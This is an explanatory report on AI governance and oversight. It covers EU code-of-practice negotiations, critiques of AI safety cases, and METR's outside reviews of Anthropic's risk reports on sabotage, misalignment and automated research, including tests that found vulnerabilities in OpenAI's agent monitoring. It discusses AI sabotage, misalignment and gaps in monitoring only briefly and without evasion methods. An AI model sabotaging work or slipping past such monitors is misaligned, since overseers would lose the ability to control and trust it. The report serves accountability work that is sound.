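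Model providers also had separate workshops with the drafters. In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that this gave the companies privileged access. They said other participants often had to submit questions through an online tool and vote on them. The drafters had a good reason to talk to the providers at length, because only the providers would have to carry out the measures. But people who did not attend the workshops could not challenge a claim made there that something was impossible.

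Each side could see the changes between drafts as a victory for the other. Early drafts listed large-scale discrimination among the main systemic risks, but the third moved it to a list that companies could choose to consider. Under the final code, providers of the most capable models must assess four risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

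Providers must normally bring in outside evaluators, but the final code exempts a provider that searches early and cannot find anyone qualified. The exemption looks like a sensible answer to a practical objection, since few people can do the work, but it could also become a loophole.

Meta's Joel Kaplan called the draft requirements unworkable in February 2025, and in July the company refused to sign the code, arguing that it went beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The signatures are some evidence that the measures are workable, though a company can sign a code that it later struggles to follow. Authors' and publishers' organisations said the copyright chapter did not protect them. Both sides can be right about different chapters, so their complaints do not necessarily show that the code is balanced, though officials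 sometimes interpret complaints from both sides that way.

### What safety engineers think of AI safety cases

Members of the profession that invented safety cases have also reviewed them. In a safety case, engineers argue from evidence that a system is safe enough for its intended use. The British nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965. AI researchers began borrowing it in about 2024, partly because it had worked in industries like nuclear power.

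Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Engineers start a safety case when they begin designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly focused theirs on the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test planes fail to crash.

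They also found gaps in the arguments. One published template gives only evidence, with no argument, for the claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. If the model has failed 100 hacking tests, for example, that supports the claim only if the tests resemble real attacks and the model was trying. A proper safety case would have to state and defend both points. Another paper suggests that arguments about a developer's organisation and culture suit only less capable systems, but Feakins and colleagues think a safe organisation matters more when a model is more capable.

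One proposal is for developers to list hazards, remove each one or make it less likely or less severe, and record who accepts the remaining risk. For biological weapons, they might first examine the training data. They cannot remove every dangerous fact from it, so they also train the model to refuse dangerous requests. That training is imperfect, so they add further safeguards. It may also make the model more inclined to flatter its users, and a named person would have to accept this side effect in writing. The record would show outside analysts which drawbacks and side effects the developer had already noticed.

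The critique shows that AI researchers departed from established practice, but not that established practice works for AI. Feakins and colleagues offer only a basic worked example and expect many of the field's quantitative methods to work poorly on such unpredictable systems. The usual calculation, which combines a hazard's probability with its severity, also breaks down when there is even a tiny chance of human extinction. They suggest the British rule that a risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, but someone still has to decide what is reasonable when the possible loss has no limit.

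Safety cases have also failed in the industries that developed them. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who wrote it assumed that a plane with decades of service must be safe. They wrote it long after the aircraft was designed, much as an AI developer might write a safety case for a finished model.

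A good document can also fail if the person making the decision does not understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that rushed schedules and AI-written paperwork make this more likely. Writing a good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but a language model can now produce a coherent one that nobody has thought through. They propose that whoever approves a release should write a statement of what they do and do not understand. Others would then test whether that person can explain the argument, use it to make predictions and say what would change their mind.

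Barrett and colleagues tried the method on two paper exercises, one of which concerned a fictional robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They devised the tests but have not yet given them to a real decision-maker. Executives may also resist being tested. Still, the idea addresses a weakness in most reviews, which examine the document but not the person who will act on it.

### Outsiders checking what developers report

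In reviews of developers' risk reports, outsiders check whether the evidence supports what the developer's staff have written. METR's *Updates* lists five such reviews of Anthropic's reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The material METR was able to see varied considerably between reviews.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was a trial run, for which Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, gave written answers and let METR interview staff. In March METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, covering the 11 February version and a revised one it received on 3 March. METR published its reviews of both versions with an account of the differences, so readers could see how Anthropic's revisions had affected METR's judgement. METR (2026) says its evidence included passages missing from the public report and Anthropic's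 answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR's next review, in May, found Anthropic's case on automated research inadequate. Anthropic had argued that catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Among other things, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* questions the evidence from a staff survey, which is consistent with what METR had learned about programmers' estimates of their own speed. METR again published two versions, and the second accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

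The two reviews of Anthropic's August report show how much a review depends on the reviewers' access to information. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but it removed nothing, and they say its comments did not change their conclusions. They could judge whether the report's reasoning was coherent, but had little way to find evidence that the report left out.

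METR reviewed the section on automated research as part of an 11-week investigation, so it could compare the public report with the private one and with other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but concludes that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (quoted in KSL). Nobody could have established this from the public report alone. Anthropic's redactions also prevented METR from publishing its more detailed estimates.

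SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, carried out a pilot review of another part of an Anthropic risk report. It wrote that an assessor would need, among other things, all the non-public data behind a risk judgement and answers to follow-up questions. The assessor could then at least publish a conclusion about the risk, even if the data stayed secret for good reason. Anthropic disclosed no such outside assessment of chemical and biological risks for its later model Mythos 5.1.

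These reviews happen because the company agrees to them. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, could have asked for an outside review of the August report but did not. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs. METR's critical findings cannot resolve this doubt, because nobody knows what a reviewer with a legal right of access would have found.

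### Review compared with embedding

METR has done both kinds of work, as well as short tests of companies' internal systems, which allows a rough comparison.

| METR's work in 2026 | People and time | Main evidence | What it could easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section | 3 people, time not published | Anthropic's internal report | Facts left out of the report |
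| Tests of Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents | 1 person, 3 weeks | Some of the monitoring and security systems | Faults in the other systems |
| Tests of OpenAI's monitoring | 2 people, one from Redwood Research, 3 weeks | The monitoring system | Dangers that monitoring does not cover |
| Investigation of research speed at Anthropic | 4 people, 11 weeks | Internal data and interviews | Topics that Anthropic excluded |

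The long investigation took about 44 person-weeks, if all four people were there throughout. If three reviewers each spent two weeks on a report, the review would take six person-weeks, so METR could review seven reports with the same labour. But the tests of OpenAI's monitoring also took six person-weeks, and they uncovered several new vulnerabilities that a written description would probably not have revealed. Work inside a company can therefore take as little labour as reviewing a report if the question is narrow.

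Confidential access also creates a security risk, because every outside group that holds an unredacted report is another place it could be stolen from. This is similar to the cryptographers' objection to storing spare keys. In August, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

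Review is usually faster, but reviewers have to wait for a document. METR published its first review of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report 29 days after the date of the version it examined. Its November review concerned models from 15 July, 16 weeks earlier, and Anthropic had finished training two newer models in the meantime. An embedded evaluator could have raised a concern while the company was still training those two models, provided that someone there was required to listen.

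A ministry can send one draft to a network engineer, a hospital and a small developer on the same day, while an embedded team sees a single organisation. Review suits flaws that a reader can find in the text, such as a key that too many people can access. It is much worse at finding a check that staff skip when they are busy, because the document's writers may not know about it or may not want to mention it. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic's Sam McCandlish as saying that reviewers form a clearer picture the more access they have. An embedded evaluator who has watched a release could tell later reviewers which questions to send with the draft, and those reviewers could ask the same questions of companies that have never admitted an evaluator.
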